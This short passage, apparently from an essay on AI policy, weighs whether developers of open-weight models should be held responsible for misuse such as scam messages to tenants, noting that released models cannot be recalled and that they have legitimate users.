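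The case for holding developers responsible anyway is that they can foresee such changes and can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. But open models also have many legitimate users, including security teams. The case is stronger for a model that can plan a break-in than for one that can write a convincing message about a flat. Models that can write such messages have been freely available for years, so holding back a new one would have done little to protect the tenants.
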